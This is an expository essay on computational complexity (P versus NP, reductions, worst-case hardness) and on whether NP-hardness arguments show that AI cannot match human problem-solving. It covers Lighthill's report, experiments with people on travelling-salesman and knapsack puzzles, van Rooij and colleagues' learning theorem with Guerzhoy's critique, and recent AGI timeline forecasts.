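# Computational hardness and forecasts of AI matching human problem-solving

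## What makes a problem computationally hard

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources a computer needs to solve a problem, and how fast that need grows as the problem gets bigger. It grew out of work by Alan Turing and others in the 1930s on what a machine can compute at all. Once computers became common in the 1960s, researchers found that nearly everything they wanted to compute was computable in Turing's sense, and they turned to what a machine could compute in a reasonable time. Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, uses the same theory because a cipher is useful only if breaking it takes unreasonably long.

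Forecasts of artificial intelligence draw on both fields. Some writers argue that the tasks people do are computationally hard and that machines will therefore fail at them. Others note that programs now play the board game Go better than any person, even though it has far more positions than any computer could list, and they expect machines to succeed at everything else too, including breaking ciphers. Both groups tend to use "hard" more loosely than complexity theorists do, which leads to many of their mistakes.

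### Problems, instances and size

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with blanks in it, and an instance is that question with the blanks filled in. For example, the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of cities, and a particular map of cities is an instance of it.

The field's standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance of SAT is a list of rules about things that can be true or false. Each rule lists alternatives, at least one of which has to hold, and the question is whether any choice of true and false obeys every rule. For example, a host choosing dinner guests might have three rules: Anna comes or Ben comes; Anna stays away or Clara comes (so Anna won't come without Clara); and Ben stays away or Clara stays away. Three people make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible guest lists, and the answer is yes because two of them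 obey all the rules: Anna with Clara, or Ben alone. Now the host adds two rules: Anna stays away or Ben comes, and Anna comes or Clara comes. The first excludes Anna with Clara and the second excludes Ben alone, so the answer becomes no.

The input size, n, is the length of the instance when written out. For SAT, the number of variables (here, guests) will do as a rough measure. The obvious method is to try every guest list, and there are 2ⁿ of them. With 100 guests, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ lists. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ lists a second would need about 40,000 years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could check all the lists for only about ten more guests.

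An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, as the input size n grows, its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Growth like 2ⁿ is exponential. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, contrasts multiplication with factoring, which means splitting a number into the primes that multiply to give it. The method taught in school multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The fastest factoring method he could cite takes a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n. That is far fewer steps than trying every divisor would take, but the number still grows much faster than any polynomial. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) reports that finding the two 97-digit primes behind one published number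 took 80 processors five months. A computer can multiply those primes almost instantly.

One reason to draw the line at polynomials is that, as Aaronson explains, changing how the input is written or how the idealised computer is designed may turn n² steps into n³ but almost never moves a problem across the border between polynomial and exponential. Polynomials also combine well, which the rest of the theory depends on: a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time.

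### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given a short proof. SAT belongs to NP because a guest list is such a proof. Anyone can check the list by reading through the host's rules once, however long the list took to find. Solutions to Sudoku and jigsaw puzzles are also quick to check. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", and Aaronson warns against the common reading "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can find the answer in polynomial time can check it without a proof.

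The definition doesn't require a quickly checkable proof when the answer is no. If a host with 100 guests and a few hundred complicated rules says that no list works, nobody knows a general way to prove it that is short enough to check quickly.

To compare two problems, theorists use a reduction: a polynomial-time recipe that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Suppose someone wants to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share one, and owns a program that only solves SAT. For each country, write three variables: "France is red", "France is green", "France is blue". One rule per country demands that at least one of its three be true. For each shared border, three more rules forbid the two countries from both being red, both green or both blue. A map with 50 countries and 120 borders turns into 150 variables and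 410 rules, and a solution to the rules translates straight back into a coloured map. (If a country comes out with two colours, keep either.)

The direction of a reduction is easy to get wrong. Translating map colouring into SAT shows that colouring is no harder than SAT, apart from polynomial overhead. It doesn't show that colouring is hard, because easy problems can also be translated into SAT. Proving that colouring is hard requires the opposite translation, from an arbitrary list of SAT rules to a map, and theorists have found one.

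A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as anything in NP. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that such problems exist by showing that SAT is one, and Leonid Levin reached an equivalent result in the Soviet Union at about the same time. Every problem in NP has a procedure for checking proposed proofs, which consists of a long series of small mechanical steps. SAT rules can describe those steps, such as "if this memory cell holds a 1 now, that cell holds a 0 at the next tick". The proof to be checked is left as a set of free variables, so the rules can all be satisfied exactly when some proof would pass.

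A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, and P and NP would be the same class. If P and NP differ, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

NP-hardness sets a lower limit on a problem's difficulty but no upper limit. Deciding whether a round trip through a given set of cities can be shorter than 5,000 kilometres is NP-complete. Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard, but it isn't a yes-or-no question, and there is no known quick way to confirm that a given tour is the shortest. Deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop is also NP-hard, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do it. The yes-or-no version of factoring is in NP, but nobody has shown it to be NP-complete or published a polynomial-time algorithm for it on an ordinary computer. People call factoring hard because many clever people have tried and failed to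 find such an algorithm.

### What a hardness result leaves open

Complexity classes describe how the number of steps grows as the input size n increases without limit. At a particular n, an exponential-time algorithm may take fewer steps than a polynomial-time one. The table gives the number of steps for four growth rates, two polynomial and two exponential.

| n | n² | n¹⁰ | 1.1ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
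| 10 | 100 | 10¹⁰ | about 3 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10²⁰ | about 13,800 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 2,048 | 4.2 million | 1.3 × 10³³ | 6 × 10⁸⁴ | 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ |

By definition, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps is efficient and one that takes 1.1ⁿ steps is inefficient. Yet at n = 2,048 the n¹⁰ algorithm needs about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, which would take some 41 million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. At n = 100 the 1.1ⁿ algorithm needs under 14,000 steps, which a phone can do almost instantly. The exponential algorithm becomes the slower of the two at around n = 686, and by n = 2,048 it is far slower, but it would be the right choice for someone whose instances never have more than a few hundred elements. Aaronson gives a more extreme pair, 1.00000001ⁿ and n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. With an input of a billion, the exponential algorithm takes about 22,000 steps, while the number of steps the polynomial one takes has 90,001 digits.

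He answers his own objection by pointing out that polynomial has matched "efficient in practice", and exponential "inefficient in practice", so often that theorists became comfortable treating them as the same. The match is a good rule of thumb, but forecasting a particular task requires knowing the size of the instances that actually come up and the running time at that size.

Asymptotic analysis also ignores constant factors. It counts an algorithm that takes 5n² steps and one that takes 5,000,000n² steps as equally fast, although if the first finishes a job in one second, the other needs about eleven and a half days. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, lists this among the conditions that people forget when they apply complexity results outside the field. Two solvers, such as a person and a computer, can have running times that grow at the same rate and still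 perform very differently on every problem they ever encounter.

NP-hardness is a property of a problem with infinitely many instances, not of any single instance. For one fixed list of guests and rules, there is always a fast program that just prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program that is.

The standard results within the family concern the worst case. If a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, then no such algorithm solves every instance, but many instances may still be easy. If a thousand guests come with a thousand rules of the form "this person must be invited", SAT is trivial. The dinner party above is easy for a less obvious reason. Each of its rules has two alternatives, and SAT with at most two alternatives per rule can be solved in polynomial time by following chains of consequences. In the five-rule version, if Anna comes, Clara and Ben must come too,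 but Ben and Clara can't both come, so Anna stays away. Then Ben has to come, and so does Clara, which breaks the same rule again. No guest list works, and we can show this without checking all eight. With three alternatives per rule, ruling out one can leave two others open, so the method no longer works, and the restricted problem is already NP-complete. A small change in which instances one expects can therefore make the difference between an easy task and a hard one, and we can infer little about the dinners people plan from the fact that planning a dinner is NP-hard. Cryptographers need a stronger property, average-case hardness, which means that instances drawn at random from a stated distribution are hard, not just a few exceptional ones.

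Finally, most of these results are conditional. SAT has been proved NP-complete, but the claim that it has no polynomial-time algorithm depends on P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved that, though essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that it is true. Some problems provably need more than polynomial time, but Aaronson notes that no problem in NP is known to be one of them. A problem with no known fast method can also turn out to have one. According to MIT Technology Review, researchers had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur found an algorithm that put it in P. Primality was never NP-complete, so this doesn't suggest that SAT will also turn out to be in P. It does show that the lack of a known fast method is weak evidence of hardness for a problem that hasn't been proved NP-complete.

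A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for SAT, but not algorithms whose running time lies between polynomial and exponential, such as n^(log n), or exponential algorithms with a base so close to 1 that the growth is negligible in practice.

### Matching people, and the forecasts

Matching human problem-solving means doing the tasks people do about as well as they do them, and people make mistakes and take shortcuts. A person planning a delivery route rarely finds the shortest one, so a machine can match that person without finding the shortest route.

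Forecasters use various standards, all more demanding than this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecast dates can depend heavily on how the standard is worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, with answers from December 2024. Respondents saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The survey's organisers say they don't fully understand the gap.

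Current forecasts differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project and dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports the June results of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI here means outperforming experts in the top tenth at non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs.

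Part of the gap comes from timing. The panel answered in April and May, while the AI Futures Project changed its forecast mostly because of a 5 November report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, largely thanks to AI itself. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The AI Futures Project had already brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.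 The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the basis of such forecasts, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. However, Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that experts had expected too little progress and that superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, had expected even less. Both groups sit on the institute's panel, which is some reason to treat 2050 as late.

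Lifland and colleagues list methods that extrapolate trends, such as how much faster staff say they work with AI and what share of research tasks AI handles. These methods don't take the complexity class of the tasks into account, but three other arguments appeal to computational hardness. The barrier argument is that machines will not reach human level because it is computationally hard to do the tasks or to build a machine that could do them. The extrapolation argument is that success on problems with vast search spaces, such as Go, shows that other hard problems will soon be solved. The ceiling argument is that hardness stops machines from getting far beyond human level even if they reach it. Naam has made a version of this argument by analogy with the computation needed to simulate molecules.

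## The argument that NP-hard tasks keep machines below human level

One version of the barrier argument starts from the tasks that people do. Written out in steps, it goes:

1. The problems people solve include NP-hard ones.
2. If P ≠ NP, machines cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently.
3. People can solve them efficiently.
4. So machines will fall short of people.

The claim about human tasks is roughly right. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates it with a salad bar. A diner who wants the tastiest possible salad can't just take every ingredient she likes, because two of them, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, may taste horrible together. She has to judge combinations, and 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 of them. Imagining one salad a second, she would need 34 years. Planning an itinerary, packing a bag and choosing which friends to invite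 to a small flat have much the same structure.

The argument reaches its conclusion only by holding machines to a stricter standard of "solving" than people. If solving a problem means finding the exact answer to every instance, however large, then the claim about machines holds, but the diner doesn't solve her problem either, because she just picks something decent. If it means finding decent answers to the instances that life usually presents, then people do solve NP-hard problems, but no theorem shows that machines can't do the same.

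### Karp's list, Lighthill's report and the first AI winter

A popular account of AI's history gives this kind of reasoning a large role. Cook's theorem showed in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. In 1972 the computer scientist Richard Karp published a list of 21 NP-complete problems, linked to SAT by chains of reductions. The list included packing a knapsack, scheduling jobs, colouring a network and finding a round trip that visits every point of a network once. Researchers had worked on many of these problems separately, and they now knew that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all the rest. A retrospective in Communications of the ACM credits Karp's paper with making P versus NP a phenomenon.

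*The first AI winter 1974–1980* (2024), a blog post, repeats a common story that Karp's result almost certainly meant AI's "toy" programs would never grow into useful systems. The post lists this as one of the causes of the "winter", a collapse in funding and confidence. The story could be wrong, because funders may not have had NP-completeness in mind and there may not have been a general collapse.

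Histories usually blame the British volume now known as the *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science in Britain, had asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI as an outsider. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his July 1972 survey early the next year with replies from other scientists. Lighthill approved of work on automation and on computer models of the brain, but was scathing about the general-purpose research in between. He gave "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion" as one general cause of the field's disappointments.

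Lighthill used "combinatorial explosion" to mean that the number of ways to combine a set of items grows extremely fast as the set gets larger. A program that has ten options at each step and needs ten steps to reach its goal faces ten billion possible sequences. Lighthill found this problem almost everywhere he looked. It cancelled out whatever theorem-proving programs gained from faster computers, and it limited programs that learned to recognise spoken words to vocabularies about as small as the ten digits. Terry Winograd at MIT had written a much-admired program that could converse about coloured blocks on a table, but Lighthill expected the explosion to prevent its methods from working in a much wider world.

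Combinatorial explosion is a weaker obstacle than NP-completeness. It defeats a program that tries every possibility, but a better method may still solve the problem efficiently. NP-completeness is evidence that no method solves every instance efficiently. For example, when each of the dinner host's rules has only two alternatives, there are still 2ⁿ possible guest lists, but a program can follow chains of consequences to find an acceptable list, or show that none exists, in polynomial time.

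AI researchers already knew that blind search fails before Lighthill pointed it out. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied in the same volume that they had known it for years, and that AI would be a dull subject if computers could produce intelligent behaviour through huge searches. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, made the same complaint in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, where he wrote that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing the combinatorial explosion.

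Lighthill never mentions Karp or NP-completeness, and the dates make any influence unlikely. Karp presented his paper in March 1972. Lighthill was already working on the survey that February, when he wrote letters to AI researchers and others that Agar cites in *What is science for?* (2020). Agar went through Lighthill's papers and found other motives. Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and the council had given him a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) follows Agar on the steer and adds that the council was worried about costs. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the survey as commissioned specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

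British AI did suffer, and the academic establishment lost confidence in it for almost a decade. In the United States, other causes fit the timing better. Funding for machine translation had largely ended after a damning report in 1966, five years before Cook's theorem. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA, the defence agency that paid for much of American AI, from funding work without a direct military use. The field didn't shrink, either. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, during what people usually call the darkest years of the winter. Membership measures interest rather than money, so a few elite laboratories may well have been short of money, but it's hard to reconcile those figures with a general collapse.

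NP-completeness did change how AI researchers saw their difficulties. The same article quotes the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, who recalls that once they applied the new theory, the key problems in planning, learning, reasoning and game playing all seemed to be NP-complete or worse. That dashed hopes of finding one method that would always work. The theory gave researchers an explanation for slow progress, but there is no sign that it influenced the people who cut the budgets.

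### Whether people can solve NP-complete problems

Aaronson examines the claim that people can do what machines can't, which goes unexamined in both Lighthill and the popular story. He argues that if people could solve arbitrary instances of NP-complete problems in polynomial time, that would be excellent evidence that no ordinary computer could simulate a person efficiently. But because factoring is in NP, anyone with this ability could also factor enormous numbers, and people are plainly bad at that. Factoring is hard for computers too, though they are far better at it than people are. Aaronson stresses that when theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that all experience suggests it is at least as hard for people as for computers.

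Aaronson doubts that people can solve even every problem in P. Testing whether a number is prime is in P, and so is working out whether everyone in a group can pair off with a partner they find acceptable. The algorithms for both are sophisticated, and hardly anyone could run them on a large instance without help. A person with enough paper and patience could follow the steps, but Aaronson asks why paper should be allowed when a computer isn't.

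McCarthy had made a related point against Lighthill, arguing that how a problem is solved depends more on the kind of problem than on who or what is solving it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". If he is right, a hard problem should be hard for both people and machines.

Aaronson considers two ways complexity might still separate people from machines. One is that the things people are uniquely good at, such as painting or writing poetry, could be incomparable with NP-complete problems, meaning that neither reduces efficiently to the other. Theorists know that incomparable problems exist. Simulating a quantum computer and solving an NP-complete problem are a plausible example, since nobody knows how to reduce either one to the other. On this view, we could not use results about NP-complete problems such as SAT and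 knapsack to draw conclusions about writing poetry.

Anyone who claims that poetry is incomparable with NP-complete problems has to say that efficient machines can't even recognise good poetry, let alone write it. Suppose that some polynomial-time algorithm could recognise a great poem. Then the question "is there a great poem of under 500 words that begins with this line?" would be in NP, because the poem itself would be a proof that could be checked quickly. The question would therefore reduce to SAT, and poetry would no longer be incomparable with NP-complete problems. Readers judge poems in a few minutes, so whatever they are doing would also have to be beyond efficient computation. Nothing rules this out, but nothing in complexity theory supports it.

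The other possibility is that people solve interesting special cases of NP-complete problems faster than any machine could. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. The SAT version has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, just over a million in all. It has 1,001 rules that give every pigeon a hole, and about 500 million more that stop any two pigeons from sharing one. A person who understands what the rules mean sees at once that no arrangement can satisfy them all. The SAT programs that Aaronson had in mind would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms must take exponential time on instances of this kind as the number of pigeons grows.

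However, the person's advantage comes from counting, which computers can also do. A program that treats the rules as sums can work out that the pigeons need at least 1,001 places and the holes provide at most 1,000. The theorems apply only to programs that reason in certain restricted ways. Aaronson argues more generally that anyone who relies on a human gift for "higher-level patterns" needs to say what those patterns are and why no polynomial-time machine could ever detect them, even one much more sophisticated than any we can imagine today.

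Aaronson also shows how strong the sceptic's claim has to be. Suppose a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and nobody would exchange more than 10²⁰ bits with it before making up their mind. In principle, the machine could pass by looking up each reply in a table of all possible conversations. The table wouldn't fit in the universe, but it is finite, so the task isn't impossible in the way that deciding whether any given program halts is impossible. The sceptic therefore has to claim that no program could do much better than the table, so that the resources needed grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this, and a proof is well out of reach, since nobody can yet prove even that P ≠ NP.

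### Experiments on people

Psychologists have also tested people on NP-hard problems, and the results that look most favourable to human ability come from the travelling salesman problem. In *Human Performance on the Traveling Salesman Problem*, MacGregor and Ormerod (1996) asked people to find the shortest round trip through sets of 10 or 20 points. Ten points allow 181,440 different tours and 20 points allow about 6 × 10¹⁶, too many for a person to check one by one. Yet people's tours were close to the best known ones, and much closer than the tours that three standard heuristics produced.

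In MacGregor and Ormerod's experiments with the travelling salesman problem, the number of points mattered less to how hard people found a problem than how many of them lay inside the outer boundary. This is because the shortest tour on a flat map always visits the boundary points in their order around the edge, so the difficulty is in fitting in the interior points. People can see the outline at a glance, and MacGregor and Ormerod concluded that their participants relied largely on perception.

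A variant of the task suggests how specialised this skill is. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who credits MacGregor and Ormerod with the finding that people do far worse when asked for the longest tour instead of the shortest. They do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to go to the farthest point each time. In complexity theory the two tasks are nearly the same, because subtracting every distance in a table from some large number turns the shortest tour into the longest. If people had a general ability to solve NP-hard problems, they should therefore be able to do both, but they seem instead to have a good eye for short paths on flat surfaces.

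People do less well on problems where vision helps them less, such as the knapsack problem. Each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilos, one item weighs 6 kilos and is worth £9, and two others each weigh 5 kilos and are worth £7. The obvious rule is to start with the item worth most per kilo, but that is the £9 item, and nothing else fits after it. The best choice is to take the other two, for £14.

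Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave people knapsack instances of varying difficulty, measured by how many items someone would have to choose correctly before the obvious rule could complete the best packing. In the example above the number is one, since after someone packs either of the 5-kilo items, the rule picks the other. People did worse as this number went up, even though the measure comes from the analysis of computer algorithms. Only a minority found the best packing, and those who did often seemed not to realise it. This also fits the theory, because there is no known quick way, in general, to confirm that a packing is the best, as with the shortest tour.

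In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco and colleagues (2022) tested whether this holds beyond one puzzle, using yes-or-no versions of the knapsack problem, the travelling salesman problem and SAT. Their measures of hardness depended on general properties of an instance, such as how tightly its constraints bind. If the dinner host has very few rules, almost any guest list will do, and if she has a great many, two of them probably clash in an obvious way. The hard instances tend to lie in between. In all three tasks, these measures predicted how long people took and how often they were wrong.

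These experiments count against the idea that people have some way around computational hardness. People make more mistakes on instances that are harder for algorithms, and do best where the problem happens to suit human vision. This doesn't prove that human solving time grows exponentially, because puzzles that a volunteer can attempt in one sitting are too small to show how the time grows. A computer can also find exact answers to puzzles of this size almost instantly, which is how experimenters can mark the volunteers' answers.

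### The tractable-cognition thesis

Cognitive scientists have used the same facts to constrain their theories. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, Iris van Rooij (2008) examines the idea that human mental capacities are limited to what a mind with finite resources can compute in a realistic time. If a theory implies that people routinely perform a computation that would take a brain billions of years, it must be wrong about what they are computing.

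In the salad bar example, a psychologist might propose that diners choose the tastiest of all possible combinations. With 60 ingredients, even a diner who could imagine a billion salads a second would need about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years, which is the figure for one salad a second.) Real diners take a minute or two, so the theory has to change. They may be doing a different and much easier computation, such as starting with a favourite and adding things that go with it, or looking only at combinations they have eaten before.

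Van Rooij argues that polynomial time is too strict a limit for such theories. Some problems have algorithms whose running time rises steeply with only one feature of the instance and slowly with everything else. One such algorithm solves the travelling salesman problem on a flat map exactly in roughly 2ᵏ × k² × n steps, where n is the number of cities and k is the number that lie inside the outer boundary. That is about 16,000 steps for 20 cities with 5 inside, but billions for 20 inner cities and a few on the boundary. A brain could therefore solve an NP-hard problem exactly if the feature that drives up the running time stayed small in the cases it met. This would also fit with MacGregor and Ormerod's finding that inner points cause most of the difficulty.

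The barrier argument is that machines will fail at certain tasks people do well because the general problem is NP-hard. According to the thesis, people's success at these tasks is instead evidence that machines could succeed too. If people do a task well in a reasonable time, with a brain of about 10¹¹ neurons, then some feasible procedure for doing it exists. The NP-hardness result must therefore apply to a harder task, one that requires exact answers or includes instances people never meet.

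This reversal depends on the premise that an ordinary computer can do what the brain does without an exponential slowdown. Changing a computer's design rarely causes more than a polynomial slowdown, and Stenseke notes that computer scientists widely accept this for neural networks too. The brain may not be a computer in this sense. Someone who denies that it is one can still defend the barrier argument, but needs evidence that people can do something no efficient computer can, and the experiments on NP-hard puzzles don't provide it. A polynomial slowdown could also be large enough to matter in practice, as the n¹⁰ example showed, but that would be an engineering problem at a given date, which better hardware or a more suitable design could reduce.

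Stenseke himself draws only conclusions that a hardness result can support. He analyses what various ethical theories require of an agent, finds that most of the theories lead to intractable problems, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He doesn't conclude that machines must be morally worse than people. He applies the same limits to human morality, which imply that a theory can't reasonably expect anyone to work out the best possible action.

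### How hard it is to reproduce human skill

The hardness of a task can't by itself put machines below people. Knowing that a task is hard also doesn't show us how to build a machine that does it as well as a person, which was what Lighthill and his critics really disagreed about. Lighthill granted that heuristic programs could succeed in narrow, specialised domains but doubted that heuristics would overcome the combinatorial explosion in wider ones. He also complained that the successful programs contained large amounts of human knowledge that programmers had put in by hand, so that in a chess program, for example, "the intelligence contribution is human". Sutherland thought it worthwhile to study how programs could use such knowledge, wherever it came from, but he agreed that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics.

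*NP-hard problems aren't always hard*, an essay on the misuse of complexity theory, also attributes the difficulty to researchers not knowing what algorithms for human-level creativity should look like. Complexity theory would describe their problem well if they had such algorithms but the algorithms took exponential time to run. People are good at avoiding formally hard problems by skipping dead ends, going for easy gains and sometimes swapping the problem for a different one. The essay's example of a task that left programs "totally clueless" was composing a symphony. By 2021 Yampolskiy could list generating art and writing poetry among the things machines did. Complexity theory hadn't changed, but researchers had found better methods, which the NP-hardness of creative tasks had never ruled out.

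Finding the methods could itself be computationally hard. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program to pass for a human might exist but take exponential resources to find. A computer could then simulate a human brain efficiently, but perhaps only with a program that people could never write. The evidence from routes and knapsacks concerns how hard the tasks are to perform, so it doesn't bear on this possibility. Supporting Kalai's suggestion would require showing that such a program is hard to find, for example by proving that no efficient method can learn human behaviour from examples of it.

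## Theorems said to rule out human-level machines

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have proved that no efficient method can learn human behaviour from examples, which is very close to Kalai's suggestion. Other researchers have looked for limits on existing systems by counting the operations a language model performs before it answers. Some of these theorems are correct as mathematics, and most of the problems arise when people infer forecasts from them.

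### Learning to behave like a person

Iris van Rooij also examined the tractable-cognition thesis, and the new theorem is compatible with it. She and her colleagues assume that thinking is a form of computation and allow that all of it may run in polynomial time. On these assumptions, a program that behaves like a person exists. They ask whether an engineer could find it by machine learning, in which a computer fits a program to examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

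Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw any number of error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to produce a program that fits in a given amount of memory and behaves roughly as people do.

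They set a very low bar for "roughly". Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. A program that picks behaviours at random is right with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program A only has to beat that by a small margin:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of the description of the situation, and the margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose the description is 100 bits long and people might show 5 of 100 possible behaviours. Random choice is right 5 percent of the time. With a margin of 1/n², Ingenia's program has to be right 5.01 percent of the time. The method may fail on some attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

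According to the theorem, no polynomial-time method can do even this. The proof is a reduction from a more artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone can draw random strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1. They know in advance that either some small, fast program gets every label right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and they have to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable, even though they are so different.

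Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They would run the method, test the resulting program on fresh strings, repeat this a number of times and keep the program that did best. If it clearly beat a coin toss, there must be a pattern in the labels, and otherwise there almost certainly isn't one. All of this takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara's result excludes. (The exclusion is conditional, like nearly everything in this field. It assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms even if the algorithms may toss coins and occasionally make mistakes, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.)

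Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it, such as language or perception. They call current systems "decoys" that look human only because nobody has tested them hard enough. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could efficiently build the pieces and put them together, they could also build the whole efficiently.

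### Human behaviour and arbitrary patterns

The main objection comes from the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy, who points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses the name AI-by-Learning for two different problems. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, the examples come from human behaviour. In the reduction, they come from whatever source the Perfect-vs-Chance instance uses, which may have nothing to do with people. The appendix to van Rooij and colleagues' paper requires Ingenia's method to work "regardless of the distribution".

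A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. It then couldn't be used to solve that problem, and there would be no contradiction. If the method must work for every possible source of examples, the proof works, but the theorem is then about learning any efficiently computable pattern. Researchers have known since Leslie Valiant's work in the 1980s that this is infeasible.

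Nothing in the proof is specific to human minds. Guerzhoy notes that one could replace "human-like AI" throughout with "recognising the objects in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that no machine could learn to do that either, though machines have been learning to do it since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

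The hardness of learning from arbitrary examples doesn't make it hard to learn from human ones, just as the NP-completeness of SAT didn't make the dinner party hard to plan. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that random dots lack. The blog post *counting arguments and ai* makes the same point about a broader family of arguments, which would matter only if the problems people want to solve were drawn at random from all possible problems.

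Guerzhoy considers the reply that the examples in the proof are not completely arbitrary, because a computer has to be able to generate them in polynomial time. He finds this reply implied in the paper and in a social media post by van Rooij. He answers that the requirement excludes far too little, since a computer can quickly generate strings of gibberish that no person would write, and the theorem covers those too.

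Van Rooij and colleagues also respond to the objection that working systems already exist. They expect their result to seem counterintuitive, and they argue that rigorous tests keep exposing large differences between machines and people. They may be right about those differences, but this doesn't support the theorem, which sets a standard barely above random guessing. They write that today's systems fail to meet "the low standard" of the theorem, which is very hard to believe for written text. A language model predicts the next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so random choice would almost never be right, and even early models did vastly better. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become longer and more complex. But the theorem doesn't specify a length at which learning becomes infeasible, and people only meet situations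 of limited length.

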